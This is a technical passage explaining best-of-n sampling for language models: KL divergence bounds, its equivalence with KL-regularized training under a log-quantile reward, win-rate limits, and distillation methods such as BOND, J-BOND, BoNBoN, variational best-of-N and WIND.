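The fourth chooser has a clear preference for better drafts and still produces only a tenth of the divergence that the formula gives.

Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, provide a bound that takes such wavering into account. For a given batch of drafts, let H be the entropy of the pick, which is zero if the chooser would always keep the same draft and ln n if every draft is equally likely to win. Then

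KL(picks ‖ base model) ≤ ln n − (average of H over batches)

The proof compares the chooser with someone who picks from the same batches at random. Random picks follow the base model's distribution. For each batch, the two sets of pick probabilities have a divergence of ln n − H. Keeping only the chosen text can't increase the divergence, by the same data-processing inequality that Mroueh used. Phan and colleagues state the result for one family of randomized choosers, but this proof uses only the pick probabilities, so it applies to any chooser.

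For the fourth chooser in the table, the bound is 0.11 nats, which is much closer to the true 0.06 than the ceiling of 0.64 is. The bound is less useful for a nearly consistent chooser such as the third, for whom it is 1.04 nats, above the ceiling. To apply the bound to people, a developer would need to know how often they would choose differently if they saw the same drafts again, but an ordinary log records only one choice per batch.

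Phan and colleagues studied soft best-of-n, which picks a draft with probability proportional to exp(r/β). As n grows, the picks approach the tilted distribution, and *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that the remaining divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Phan and colleagues prove that the picks are never farther from the base model than the tilted distribution is. In the two-output example with a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.455, the tilted distribution is the 90/10 split, at 0.37 nats. Soft best-of-n with those settings can't exceed 0.37 nats even with 1,000 drafts, for which the formula gives 5.91. An earlier bound from *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* depends only on n, β and the range of the rewards, and in this example it rises toward 2.20 nats as n grows.

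For soft best-of-n, the pick probabilities are known, so a developer can calculate ln n − H for each batch and average the results. Phan and colleagues prove that this average exceeds the tilted distribution's divergence by less than ln 2 for any number of drafts. The largest excess they found in experiments was about 0.15 nats. In their tests on artificial distributions, averaging 16 batches was enough to give a reliable upper estimate.

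### From divergence back to the number of drafts

The formula gives only the maximum divergence that picking from n drafts can produce, so a known divergence sets a minimum on n. Suppose the 90/10 model from the two-output example learned its distribution from one round of picks and reproduces them exactly. Its divergence is 0.37 nats. The maximum is 0.19 nats for two drafts and 0.43 for three, so the chooser must have had at least three drafts.

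The output probabilities give a better lower bound on the number of drafts than the KL divergence does. Choosing among three drafts can raise the probability of a 50% output to at most 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, so reaching 90% takes at least four. KL divergence reduces all the likelihood ratios to one average, and the minimum it gives here is only three.

Averaging over prompts can lose far more. Suppose a company always keeps the best of 16 drafts. Half the prompts ask for letters, and the other half ask for facts that the base model already gets right, in the same words, 99% of the time. The letters have a divergence of 1.84 nats and the facts about 0.01, for an average of 0.92. With that average, the formula would give about six drafts instead of 16. The average is low because the drafts of a factual answer are nearly always identical, so choosing among them barely changes the output.

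The upper bound rises with each round of selection and training. If the model learns the picks exactly and the company then chooses among n of the new model's drafts, the bound after k rounds is the formula with nᵏ in place of n, regardless of how the company chooses.

Exceeding the ceiling is more informative. If a company recorded a single round of picks from four drafts, and the trained model uses some phrase ten times as often as the base model did on the same prompts, the picks can't fully explain the increase. Either the records are incomplete or something in training other than the picks changed the model.

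## Best-of-n as a solution of KL-regularized training, 2024 to 2025

Research published in 2024 showed that choosing the number of drafts, n, can be equivalent to choosing the strength of the KL penalty, β. Best-of-n is the exact optimum of KL-regularized training if the reward depends on how an output ranks among the base model's outputs instead of on its raw score.

### From n to β

*BOND* gives the argument, which assumes that the base model never writes the same output twice and that no two outputs have the same score. As before, u is an output's quantile among the base model's outputs.

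1. Best-of-n multiplies the base probability of an output at quantile u by n · uⁿ⁻¹.
2. Any positive number is the exponential of its logarithm, so uⁿ⁻¹ = exp((n − 1) · ln u).
3. The tilted distribution multiplies the base probability by exp(r/β) / Z. This is the same factor if r = ln u, β = 1/(n − 1) and Z = 1/n.

The best of 2 drafts therefore corresponds to β = 1, the best of 4 to β = 1/3, and the best of 16 to β = 1/15. With n = 1 the penalty is infinite and the model doesn't change. The number of drafts doesn't have to be whole. A β of 0.455 corresponds to 3.2 drafts, and a developer could train a model toward that distribution even though it's impossible to sample a fractional number of drafts.

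Best-of-n is the tilted distribution for the same reward, ln u, at every n, so changing n changes only the strength of the KL penalty. The shared reward makes this result informative, because any distribution p that produces only outputs the base model can produce is the tilted distribution for some reward, namely β times the log-likelihood ratio of p to the base model.

When drafts can repeat, this is no longer quite true. With F(y) and F⁻(y) again for the probabilities that a fresh output scores no higher than y and strictly lower, the exact reward in *BOND* is

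r(y) = ln F(y) + [1/(n − 1)] · ln Σᵢ [F⁻(y)/F(y)]ⁱ⁻¹, with i running from 1 to n

The second term, which depends on n, corrects for repeated drafts and lies between 0 and (ln n)/(n − 1). If the base model almost never repeats itself, the correction is nearly the same for all but the worst outputs, and adding the same constant to every reward does not change the solution. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* shows that, for d equally likely outputs and n of at least 4, the divergence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution without the correction is about n/(8(n − 2)d²). With 1,000 outputs and 16 drafts, the divergence is about one seven-millionth of a nat.

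### A reward for avoiding bad outputs

The log quantile is 0 for the best possible output, −0.69 for the median and −4.61 for an output at the 1st percentile. Moving an output from the 1st percentile to the 10th raises its reward by 2.30, while moving it from the 90th to the 99th raises it by only 0.10. The reward therefore does much more to discourage bad outputs than to favor the best over the good. Under best-of-4, the best possible output becomes 4 times as likely and one at the 90th percentile 2.9 times as likely, but one at the 10th percentile becomes 250 times less likely.

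Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer squares a set of positive scores, or switches to a reward model that gives different numbers but ranks all outputs the same way, best-of-n returns the same distribution. It also compares outputs only within a single prompt, so a prompt on which scores vary widely gets no more weight than one on which they hardly vary.

Raw rewards give a different result. Suppose rewards follow a normal distribution on two prompts, with a standard deviation of 1 on the first and 3 on the second. KL-regularized training with β = 1 would ideally move the model 0.5 nats on the first prompt and 4.5 nats on the second, for an average of 2.5. Best-of-32 moves the model 2.5 nats on both.

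*BOND* conjectures that ignoring the size of scores and concentrating on bad outputs both make this reward harder to exploit. Ignoring the size of scores does protect against a reward model that gives a mediocre output an absurdly high score, since the output can gain no more than first place. But it doesn't protect against a wrong ranking. An output wrongly ranked first still wins whenever the base model draws it, which happens nearly always when n is large enough.

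### Four outputs and a raw reward

Best-of-n can give very different results from training on the raw reward. For example, suppose a base model has four equally likely outputs, which the reward model scores 0, 1, 2 and 10. Best-of-2 selects the worst output only if both drafts are that output, which has probability 1/16. It selects the others with probabilities 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, in order of increasing score. Tilting by the raw reward with β = 1, the value that corresponds to two drafts, puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring output.

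| Distribution | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 10 | KL, in nats | Average reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 3.25 | 50% |
| Best-of-2 | 6.3% | 18.8% | 31.3% | 43.8% | 0.17 | 5.19 | 65.6% |
| Raw reward, β = 1 | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 99.95% | 1.38 | 10.00 | 87.5% |
| Raw reward, β = 7.5 | 13.8% | 15.8% | 18.0% | 52.4% | 0.17 | 5.76 | 64.7% |

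No other β would make the raw reward reproduce best-of-2. In this example, equal gaps in reward produce equal ratios of probability under the tilted distribution. The rewards 0, 1 and 2 are equally spaced, but best-of-2 makes the second output 3 times as likely as the first and the third only 1.67 times as likely as the second.

With β = 7.5, the solution for the raw reward has the same divergence as best-of-2, 0.17 nats. Its average reward is higher, because no distribution with that divergence can exceed it, but best-of-2 has the higher win rate. The divergence alone is therefore not enough to tell the two apart.

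If the last output scored 3 instead of 10, the best-of-2 probabilities would not change, while the raw reward with β = 1 would give that output 64% instead of 99.95%. The correction for repeats matters in this example because, with only four outputs, two drafts are often identical. Without the correction, the log quantiles would give 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) stress that best-of-n is not the optimum of KL-regularized training on the raw reward. The two match at the extremes but differ in between. One draft or an infinite KL penalty gives the base model, while unlimited drafts or no penalty gives only the highest-scoring output.

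*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* identifies the only case in which the paths coincide for outputs that are treated as single units and never repeat. The reward must have a maximum, and the gap between that maximum and an output's reward must follow an exponential distribution with mean (n − 1)β. In other words, the raw reward must already be a log quantile, up to a scale factor and an added constant.

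With other reward distributions, best-of-n can still come fairly close to the tilted distribution. If rewards are normally distributed, best-of-4 diverges by 0.11 nats from the tilted distribution with the same KL from the base model. For best-of-1,000 the divergence is 0.67 nats, because best-of-1,000 narrows the spread of rewards to about a third of the base model's, while the tilted distribution leaves it unchanged.

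### Equivalence for very long outputs

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, kept the raw reward and looked for an equivalence in long outputs. They made two strong assumptions: the model draws each of its m tokens independently from the same distribution, and the reward is the sum of a fixed score for each token. They let the number of drafts grow exponentially with length, n = exp(mδ), where δ is the KL allowed per token. They then proved that

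KL(best-of-n ‖ tilted distribution) / m → 0 as m grows

Under these assumptions, only the mix of tokens in an output affects its reward. A mix that diverges from the base model's usual mix by δ nats per token appears about once in exp(mδ) outputs. A sample of that many outputs will therefore contain nearly every mix within that distance and almost none beyond it, and best-of-n keeps the one with the highest reward. KL-constrained training also maximizes reward within a given distance of the base model.

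To get from similar rewards to similar distributions, Yang and colleagues use a lemma that does not need either assumption. Suppose a model's divergence from the base model is no larger than that of the tilted distribution, and its average reward is lower by at most ε. Then

KL(model ‖ tilted distribution) ≤ ε/β

This follows from the identity that Korbak and colleagues used, in which the penalized reward falls short of its maximum by exactly β times this divergence. Any method that gets nearly the highest possible reward for its KL must therefore produce nearly the tilted distribution.

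The two distributions still differ because the tilted distribution keeps the tokens independent and best-of-n does not. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a model writes two tokens and a chooser keeps the better of two drafts. The best token then appears in each position 33.4% of the time. If the positions were independent, it would fill both 11.2% of the time, but it does so only 7.8% of the time, because a draft with one excellent token often wins regardless of the other token.

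The theorem requires many drafts, with n at about 22,000 for a 100-token answer and a budget of 0.1 nats per token. The theorem also divides the divergence by the answer's length, m, so the total divergence between the two distributions may keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than m.

In numerical tests on randomly generated examples, Yang and colleagues found that best-of-n matched the tilted distribution more closely than the theorem guarantees. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence was at most 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. The rewards in these tests were logarithms of random probabilities. If the random numbers were evenly spread before scaling, their logarithms have the exponential shape for which the equivalence is exact, so the tests may have been unusually favorable.

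*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* removes the least realistic assumption by proving the same limit for models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The reward must still be a sum of scores for short stretches of text. A penalty for repeated words meets this requirement, but a reward model that judges a whole letter generally does not.

### The win-rate ceiling

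Best-of-n does even better if the goal is to win comparisons. Beirami and colleagues explain why with a simple count. Draw n + 1 outputs from the base model, give n of them to the chooser and keep the last as the opponent. Each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent has the best one with probability 1/(n + 1). Without ties, the win rate of best-of-n against the base model is therefore

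n/(n + 1)

The win rate is 66.7% for two drafts, 80% for four and 94.1% for sixteen. If outputs can repeat, it is lower by at most (n − 1)/2 times the probability that two independent drafts are identical. As n grows, it then approaches 1 − ε/2, where ε is the base model's probability of producing the best output. In the four-output example the limit is 87.5%, because the base model also produces the best output a quarter of the time and ties.

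By the same counting argument, however someone picks from n drafts, a judge with consistent scores will prefer the picks to the base model's outputs at most n/(n + 1) of the time, counting ties as half. Reaching a win rate of W through a single round of selection therefore requires at least W/(1 − W) drafts. For example, a model that beats its base model 90% of the time must have learned from picks among at least nine drafts, or from something other than a single round of selection.

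*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* compares these win rates with the best that any model could achieve at the same KL. An output at quantile u beats a random base-model output with probability u, so a model's win rate is the average of u over its outputs. Maximizing the win rate at a given KL is therefore KL-regularized training with u itself as the reward. The optimal model multiplies the base probabilities by a factor proportional to exp(c · u), where the allowed KL determines c. Its win rate and KL are

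win rate W = 1/(1 − e⁻ᶜ) − 1/c

KL = c · W − ln[(eᶜ − 1)/c]

Setting this KL equal to that of best-of-n gives the following comparison:

| n | KL, in nats | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible win rate | Largest likelihood ratio, best-of-n | Largest likelihood ratio, optimal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% | 4 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.12% | 94.13% | 16 | 17.0 |

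Best-of-n is never more than one percentage point below the optimum, and the gap is largest at n = 2. In every row, the optimal model makes some outputs more than n times as likely. Choosing among n drafts cannot do this, even though it can produce the same KL.

Two distributions can also differ and still have similar win rates. In Beirami and colleagues' three-output example, best-of-4 produces the worst output 1% of the time, the middle one 65% and the best one 34%. For the model with the highest win rate at the same KL, the figures are 4%, 55% and 41%. Its win rate is 72.4%, compared with 71.7% for best-of-4.

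The theorem assumes that outputs practically never repeat and that the judge ranks them exactly as the chooser does. It does not establish how much of the advantage remains when a reward model ranks outputs wrongly. Win rate may also be the wrong goal, because it counts a slight improvement as much as a large one. Few other goals are available when preferences are collected as choices between two outputs, but a hospital that cares how serious an error is would want a reward whose scale reflects that.

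### Softening the choice

Soft best-of-n brings selection closer to ordinary KL-regularized training by using the raw scores. It selects each draft with probability equal to its exp(r/β) divided by the sum of exp(r/β) over all n drafts. When n is large, this sum is close to n · Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the base model q. Each output then appears with probability close to q(y|x) · exp(r/β)/Z, which is the tilted distribution.

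The number of drafts and β can be set separately, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* describes the limiting cases. The procedure approaches ordinary best-of-n as β shrinks toward zero, and a random pick among the drafts, equivalent to sampling from the base model, as β grows. As the number of drafts increases, the output distribution approaches the tilted distribution if β is held fixed, and concentrates on the highest-scoring output if β is near zero.

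The 1/n rate of approach to the tilted distribution comes from a bound in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*:

KL(tilted distribution ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ ln(1 + V/n)

Here V is the variance of exp(r/β) under the base model, divided by the square of its mean. In the two-output example, where the tilted distribution is 90/10, V is 0.64. Soft best-of-n gives 83/17 with four drafts and 89/11 with sixteen, while ordinary best-of-4 overshoots to 94/6.

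The bound is loose in this example. It allows a divergence of 0.148 nats for four drafts and 0.039 for sixteen, while the actual values are 0.021 and 0.0006. The same paper argues that 1/n is the best possible rate in general, but here quadrupling the number of drafts cuts the divergence by a factor of 37. A rate of 1/n² is more plausible for large n, since the error in each output's probability shrinks roughly like 1/n and KL behaves like a squared distance.

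A small β can require a very large number of drafts. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence below 0.01 nats takes about 550,000 drafts by the paper's bound. The four-output example with β = 1 shows why. The tilted distribution gives the last output 99.95%, but soft best-of-2 can pick it only if the base model draws it, which happens in 43.75% of batches of two. Batches of 25 are needed for the output to appear more than 99.9% of the time.

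When β is not too small, soft best-of-n can achieve a higher reward than ordinary best-of-n for the same KL. In one example from the same paper, three outputs have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Ordinary best-of-n achieves noticeably less than the highest possible reward for its KL until n reaches about 50, while soft best-of-n with a suitable β stays close to the maximum throughout.

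If the reward model is perfect, softening can leave the average reward below the maximum by as much as β · ln(1/ε), even with unlimited drafts, where ε is again the base probability of the best output. Ordinary best-of-n would approach the maximum as the number of drafts grows. The case for softening is stronger when the reward model is weak, as experiments in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* illustrate.

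### Ideal distributions and trained models

All these equivalences compare ideal distributions, one prompt at a time. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, show that soft best-of-n with unlimited drafts matches the optimum of RLHF when both use the same β, provided the reward is bounded and the reward model is exactly right. They call this optimum "unconstrained", meaning it can assign any probability to any output. A neural network can't do that because it uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change that helps with letters may also alter its answers to factual questions.

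Training may also fail to reach the optimum even when the network could represent it. Ziegler and colleagues' early PPO runs got much less reward than the best available at the same KL. In Amini and colleagues' experiments with a GPT-2 model that writes movie reviews, actual best-of-n gave a better combination of win rate and KL than any of the trained models, including those trained to imitate it.

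Controlling divergence through n also has a practical advantage over an explicit penalty, according to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. A penalty requires estimating the KL from a limited number of samples, and an optimizer can exploit errors in that estimate by moving the model in ways the estimate misses. Keeping the best of 16 drafts requires no estimate, and the KL of the picks from the original model can't exceed 1.84 nats. This bound applies only to the picks, so a model trained on them can still end up farther away.

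If training reached its ideal, a model's history would be even harder to recover. One developer could train on the picks from sets of 16 drafts, and another could run reinforcement learning with the log-quantile reward and β = 1/15. For a base model that never produces the same output twice, both would arrive at the same distribution, with the same likelihood ratio for each output and the same KL divergence of 1.84 nats from the base model, even though the second developer never picked one draft out of 16.

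## Training a model to reproduce the best-of-n distribution, 2023 to 2026

A model that reproduced the best-of-n distribution perfectly would have the same KL divergence from its base model as that distribution does. In practice, training doesn't reproduce it exactly, and the loss function determines whether the model diverges more or less. Two models trained on the same selected samples with different losses can therefore differ in how far they diverge from the base model.

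### Fine-tuning on the winners

Meta used the simplest method, which it called rejection sampling, to train its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. It fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, in repeated rounds, as in RAFT. Amini and colleagues describe the aim as cloning best-of-n's behavior into the model.

*BOND*, by a team at Google DeepMind, explains which divergence this training reduces. The loss is the average of −ln p over the picks. As with STaR's filtered answers, that average equals a constant plus

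KL(best-of-n ‖ model)

Researchers call this the forward KL divergence. The backward KL divergence, KL(model ‖ best-of-n), compares the same two distributions but averages over the trained model's outputs instead of the picks. Both measure how far the trained model is from the picks, not from the base model, and both are zero if the model matches the distribution of the picks exactly.

If it can't, the two divergences lead to different compromises. Suppose a base model's letters differ only in the greeting and the closing, each of which is formal or casual with equal probability. A chooser sees six drafts and keeps one whose greeting and closing match, with no preference between formal and casual. The pick is mixed only if all six drafts are mixed, which happens one time in 64. Now suppose the model in training is too crude to coordinate the two parts and has to choose each independently.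 Minimizing each divergence exactly gives:

| Distribution | Both formal | Both casual | Mixed | KL from the base model, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-6 picks | 49.2% | 49.2% | 1.6% | 0.61 |
| Model trained on forward KL | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| Model trained on backward KL | 96.4% | 0.03% | 3.6% | 1.21 |

The forward divergence is large if the model rarely writes something the picks often contain. Minimizing it therefore makes the model use both styles. Because the model can't coordinate them, half its letters are mixed, and it ends up identical to the base model. The backward divergence is large if the model writes things the picks rarely contain. Minimizing it makes the model use only one style (either works equally well), which puts it twice as far from the base model as the picks are. Researchers call the first behavior mode-covering and the second mode-seeking.

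Real language models can match a greeting to a closing, but fine-tuning them on winners can still move them too far from the base model. Amini and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 model on winning movie reviews, with n between 10 and 600. It moved farther from the base model than models trained by other methods, and its reward was not high enough to justify the distance. Even at n = 600, the best-of-n distribution diverges from the base model by at most 5.4 nats. But the loss is computed only on the recorded winners, one per prompt, and a model can fit those while also changing how it writes everything else.

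### Estimating a quantile

Minimizing the forward divergence takes only a set of picks. The backward divergence also requires the probability that best-of-n would have given to whatever the model has just written. If outputs practically never repeat, the logarithm of that probability is

ln q(y|x) + (n − 1) · ln u + ln n

The base model supplies q and n is known, so the only unknown is the output's quantile u. Once a developer has estimated u, ordinary reinforcement learning can train the model. *BOND* shows that the gradient of the backward divergence is, up to a constant factor, the usual policy gradient with the log quantile as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1).

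BOND estimates u by sampling several outputs from the base model for the same prompt and taking the fraction that score no higher than the output being evaluated. If 14 out of 16 do, the estimate is 0.875. The estimates are poor for low-scoring outputs. An output at the 10th percentile scores below all 16 samples about 19% of the time, which gives an estimate of zero and a logarithm of minus infinity, so a working version needs a minimum estimate above zero.

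A large n also magnifies small errors in the estimated quantile u, because best-of-n raises u to the power n − 1. Estimating 0.85 when the true quantile is 0.90 lowers the calculated probability by 16% for n = 4 and by a factor of 37 for n = 64. The team also tried training a network to predict quantiles, using one base-model sample per prompt at each step. For n = 8, it worked about as well as counting.

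### Mixing the two divergences

BOND minimizes a weighted average of both divergences, a form of the Jeffreys divergence:

(1 − w) · KL(best-of-n ‖ model) + w · KL(model ‖ best-of-n)

The first term is fine-tuning on winners and the second is reinforcement learning on log quantiles, so each training step combines the two.

The team tested three mixes, w = 0, 0.5 and 1, on XSum, a collection of news articles with short summaries. The base model was a T5 model already trained to summarize, and the reward model scored summaries on whether they followed from their articles. Training used 16 samples per prompt to estimate quantiles, and evaluation used 32. With n = 8, the equal mix reduced both divergences, whereas training on one divergence alone reduced the other much less. The equal mix also raised the average log quantile about as much as the backward divergence alone, and more than the forward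 divergence alone. Tests with n = 4 and n = 16 gave similar results.

Fine-tuning on winners therefore reproduced less of the effect of selection than training on the other two mixes did, although all three used the same base model and chooser.

### Many rounds of a small choice

Setting n to 1,000 would give a strong effect, but each winner would require 1,000 samples and the quantile errors would become severe. The n at which over-optimization begins is also hard to predict. Iterative BOND instead distills best-of-n repeatedly with a small n. It trains the model to reproduce the best-of-n distribution of an anchor, initially the base model. After a number of steps, the current model becomes the anchor for the next round.

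Since M perfect rounds with the same chooser equal one round of best-of-nᴹ, the most they can move the model is given by

KL(model ‖ base model) ≤ M · ln n − (1 − n⁻ᴹ)

For best-of-2, the numbers are:

| Rounds | Equivalent number of drafts | Maximum KL, in nats | Maximum win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
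| 10 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 12.86 | 99.9999% |

The number of equivalent drafts doubles each round, but the increase in divergence per round soon levels off near ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Ten rounds need 20 drafts per prompt instead of 1,024. After the tenth round, the win rate can barely rise, while the maximum divergence more than doubles over the next ten rounds. In late rounds, divergence is therefore a fair measure of how many selections have been made, but it indicates little about how much the outputs have improved.

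The team compared iterative BOND, with n = 2 and n = 4 and a new anchor every 1,000 steps, to ordinary BOND with n fixed at 4, 8 and 16. The fixed runs stopped improving early, and sooner with smaller n. The iterative runs kept gaining reward, faster with n = 4 than with n = 2. When the team plotted log quantile against divergence from the base model, both kinds of run followed essentially the same curve. On this task, with one reward model and one loss, divergence therefore indicated how much selection had been trained into a model, whether the run was iterative or fixed.

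The runs with a fixed target had a built-in stopping point, when the model matched the best-of-16 distribution. Iterative BOND has no such point, so the developer has to decide when the reward model is no longer trustworthy.

### J-BOND

J-BOND is the team's practical version of this procedure. Generating text is the slowest part of such training, so J-BOND uses only three outputs per prompt at each step:

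1. Draw one output from the model in training and two from the anchor.
2. Train the model to imitate the better of the two anchor outputs. This is the forward part.
3. Give the model's own output a reward of −ln 16, about −2.77, if it scores below both anchor outputs, and zero otherwise. Subtract the log-likelihood ratio between the model and the anchor, and make a policy-gradient update. This is the backward part.
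4. Move the anchor's weights a small fraction of the way toward the model's, 2% in the main experiments.

The value −ln 16 makes the reward correct at the median. A median output scores below both anchor outputs a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −0.69, or ln 0.5. At quantile u, the average is −2.77 · (1 − u)². This gives −2.25 at the 10th percentile, close to the correct −2.30, but −2.72 instead of −4.61 at the 1st percentile. J-BOND therefore penalizes the very worst outputs less than exact best-of-2 would.

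The fourth step makes the anchor a moving average of recent versions of the model. The team compared this with replacing the anchor every 50 steps, which moves it at about the same speed. On Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, the reward rose equally fast either way, but the moving average kept the model significantly closer to the base model. An extra penalty on divergence from the anchor slowed the model down and could also improve the reward at a given KL. Neither change affects the chooser or the number of drafts, so part of a model's divergence comes from training details unrelated to the amount of selection.

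The team then compared J-BOND on Gemma 7B with four REINFORCE runs, which used KL penalties of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. REINFORCE's results depended heavily on the penalty. J-BOND's KL divergence grew almost linearly, as the formula would suggest for rounds of selection at a steady pace, and J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given KL than any of the REINFORCE runs.

That reward came from the reward model both methods were optimizing, so the team also ran independent tests on the best checkpoint from each method. J-BOND scored 54.2% on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, against 45.4% for REINFORCE, and 31.2% against 26.6% on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA. It led by about one point on two other benchmarks. Google's Gemini model also compared each method's answers with those of three Mistral models on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, and J-BOND's average scores were only 0.01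 to 0.03 higher than REINFORCE's. The evidence that J-BOND achieves a better trade-off between reward and KL is stronger than the evidence that readers would notice a difference.

Google used J-BOND to train the Gemma 1.1 models, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1, according to the first version of *BOND*. The team relates the method to Christiano and colleagues' iterated amplification, treating drawing and comparing several outputs as the amplification step.

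### Learning from the best and the worst

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch introduced BoNBoN in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. The method draws eight outputs per prompt and uses the worst as well as the best in training.

The loss builds on the log-likelihood ratio of best-of-n, ln n + (n − 1) · ln u. Over many batches, ln u averages −1/n for the best output and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst. Under exact best-of-n, the average gap between their log-likelihood ratios is therefore

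(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

which is 18.15 nats for n = 8. One part of the loss is the squared difference between the model's gap and this target, as in IPO. Since the target follows from n, there is no β to tune.

The other part is ordinary fine-tuning on the best outputs. Of the 18.15-nat gap, 16.95 nats come from making the worst output less likely and only 1.20 from making the best one more likely. As with DPO, a model could produce the same gap by moving probability to outputs that nobody had ranked. The method probably needs the fine-tuning to counteract this.

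### Variational best-of-N

Amini and colleagues minimize the backward divergence alone, with a fixed n. Their method, variational best-of-N, uses PPO and estimates the quantiles from base-model outputs drawn before training. A larger n requires no extra computation, because it only changes a number in the loss. With n = 10, estimates from 32 samples took ten minutes to prepare on one GPU and gave results competitive with those from larger samples.

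They tested it on the GPT-2 model that writes movie reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the reward model and 5,000 prompts, each the first few tokens of a review. For each method they trained 32 or 33 models at different strengths, then identified which were on the Pareto front. A model is on the front if no other trained model does better on reward, or on win rate, without a larger KL.

| Method | Share of the front for win rate | Share of the front for average reward |
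|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-N | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Variational best-of-N came closest to best-of-n on both measures. The shares count models, so they don't measure how much one method beat another. DPO, which learns from comparisons, did well on win rate, and PPO, which maximizes the raw reward, did well on reward. Models at the same KL can therefore rank differently depending on which measure is used.

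For summarization, Amini and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter base model with n = 100 and judged its outputs with a separate, larger reward model. Best-of-100 did best at every sampling temperature. Variational best-of-N clearly beat PPO at the two lower temperatures and matched it at the two higher ones. DPO and BoNBoN kept up only at low temperatures. This comparison does not hold KL constant. The PPO runs used β = 0.05, whereas 100 drafts correspond to a β of about 0.01 for the log-quantile reward, and the two rewards have different scales. Some of variational best-of-N's advantage may therefore come from moving farther from the base model.

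One example gives a rough idea of the remaining gap. For a Reddit post about a couple stuck in a rut, the base model's summary had a reward of 3.08, PPO's 4.59, variational best-of-N's 6.79 and best-of-100's 9.18. Variational best-of-N, the distilled model, got about 60% of the gain from selection on this post. RAFT had kept a little over half.

*BOND* reports that J-BOND had a better trade-off between reward and KL than variational best-of-N on Gemma 7B, with n from 4 to 512. However, that version of variational best-of-N used J-BOND's crude reward from two anchor outputs, because estimating accurate quantiles for millions of prompts would have taken too much compute. The test therefore compares the methods at a scale where variational best-of-N lacks accurate quantiles, one of its main strengths.

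### Where the rounds end

If a developer keeps repeating best-of-n distillation without a constraint on how far the model can move, the model eventually produces only the highest-scoring output. *Faster WIND* (2024) describes the end point of repeated distillation as the equilibrium of a game between two models, in which the higher-scoring output wins. The game can include a penalty for moving away from an anchor model. The paper's method, WIND (short for "win rate dominance"), aims for a similar equilibrium directly. In experiments on several benchmarks, it matched or beat J-BOND and other methods with less sampling and training.

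Dai and Du give the equation that the WIND model p satisfies. Writing β for the penalty,

p(y|x) ∝ q(y|x) · exp(w(y)/β)

where w(y) is the probability that y scores at least as high as a fresh output from p itself. This resembles a tilted distribution, but the reward depends on the solution. As the model improves, its own outputs become harder to beat, and a mediocre output earns less.

If outputs never repeat, the equation can be solved exactly. Let W(u) be the win rate of an output at the base model's quantile u. The slope of W is the likelihood ratio, so W′(u) is proportional to exp(W(u)/β), with W(0) = 0 and W(1) = 1. With a = 1 − exp(−1/β), the solution is

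likelihood ratio = β · a / (1 − a · u)

KL(p ‖ q) = 1/(2β) + ln(β · a)

For β = 0.2, the WIND model diverges from the base model by 0.88 nats, the same as best-of-n with about 5.5 drafts. The WIND model makes the very best outputs 29 times as likely as the base model does, while best-of-n makes them 5.5 times as likely. The WIND model beats the base model 81% of the time. Best-of-n, which is nearly optimal against the base model, beats it 85% of the time.

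The penalty pulls the model back toward the base model, so a developer can run any number of rounds toward this equilibrium without the KL divergence going much above 0.88 nats. The divergence then depends on β rather than the number of rounds. The likelihood ratios still give some evidence of the selection, since a single choice among fewer than 29 drafts could not make an output 29 times as likely.

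### Training a model to propose drafts

All these methods are meant to make selection unnecessary after training. A service that can keep selecting may want a different model. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, train the generator to do well when a chooser will pick from its drafts. In the reinforcement-learning version, they maximize the true reward of the draft the chooser keeps, so the training accounts for the chooser's mistakes. In the supervised version, they maximize the probability that best-of-n would return an expert's answer.

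A mathematical problem stands in the way. Training needs to know how a small change in the model affects the result, and picking the maximum of n scores has no useful derivative. Chow and colleagues replace best-of-n with a close approximation, a tilted distribution with the win rate against the model's own outputs as the reward. For tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong, they use an exact formula. If a single draft is wrong with probability f and the chooser always recognizes a right answer, best-of-n succeeds with probability

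1 − fⁿ

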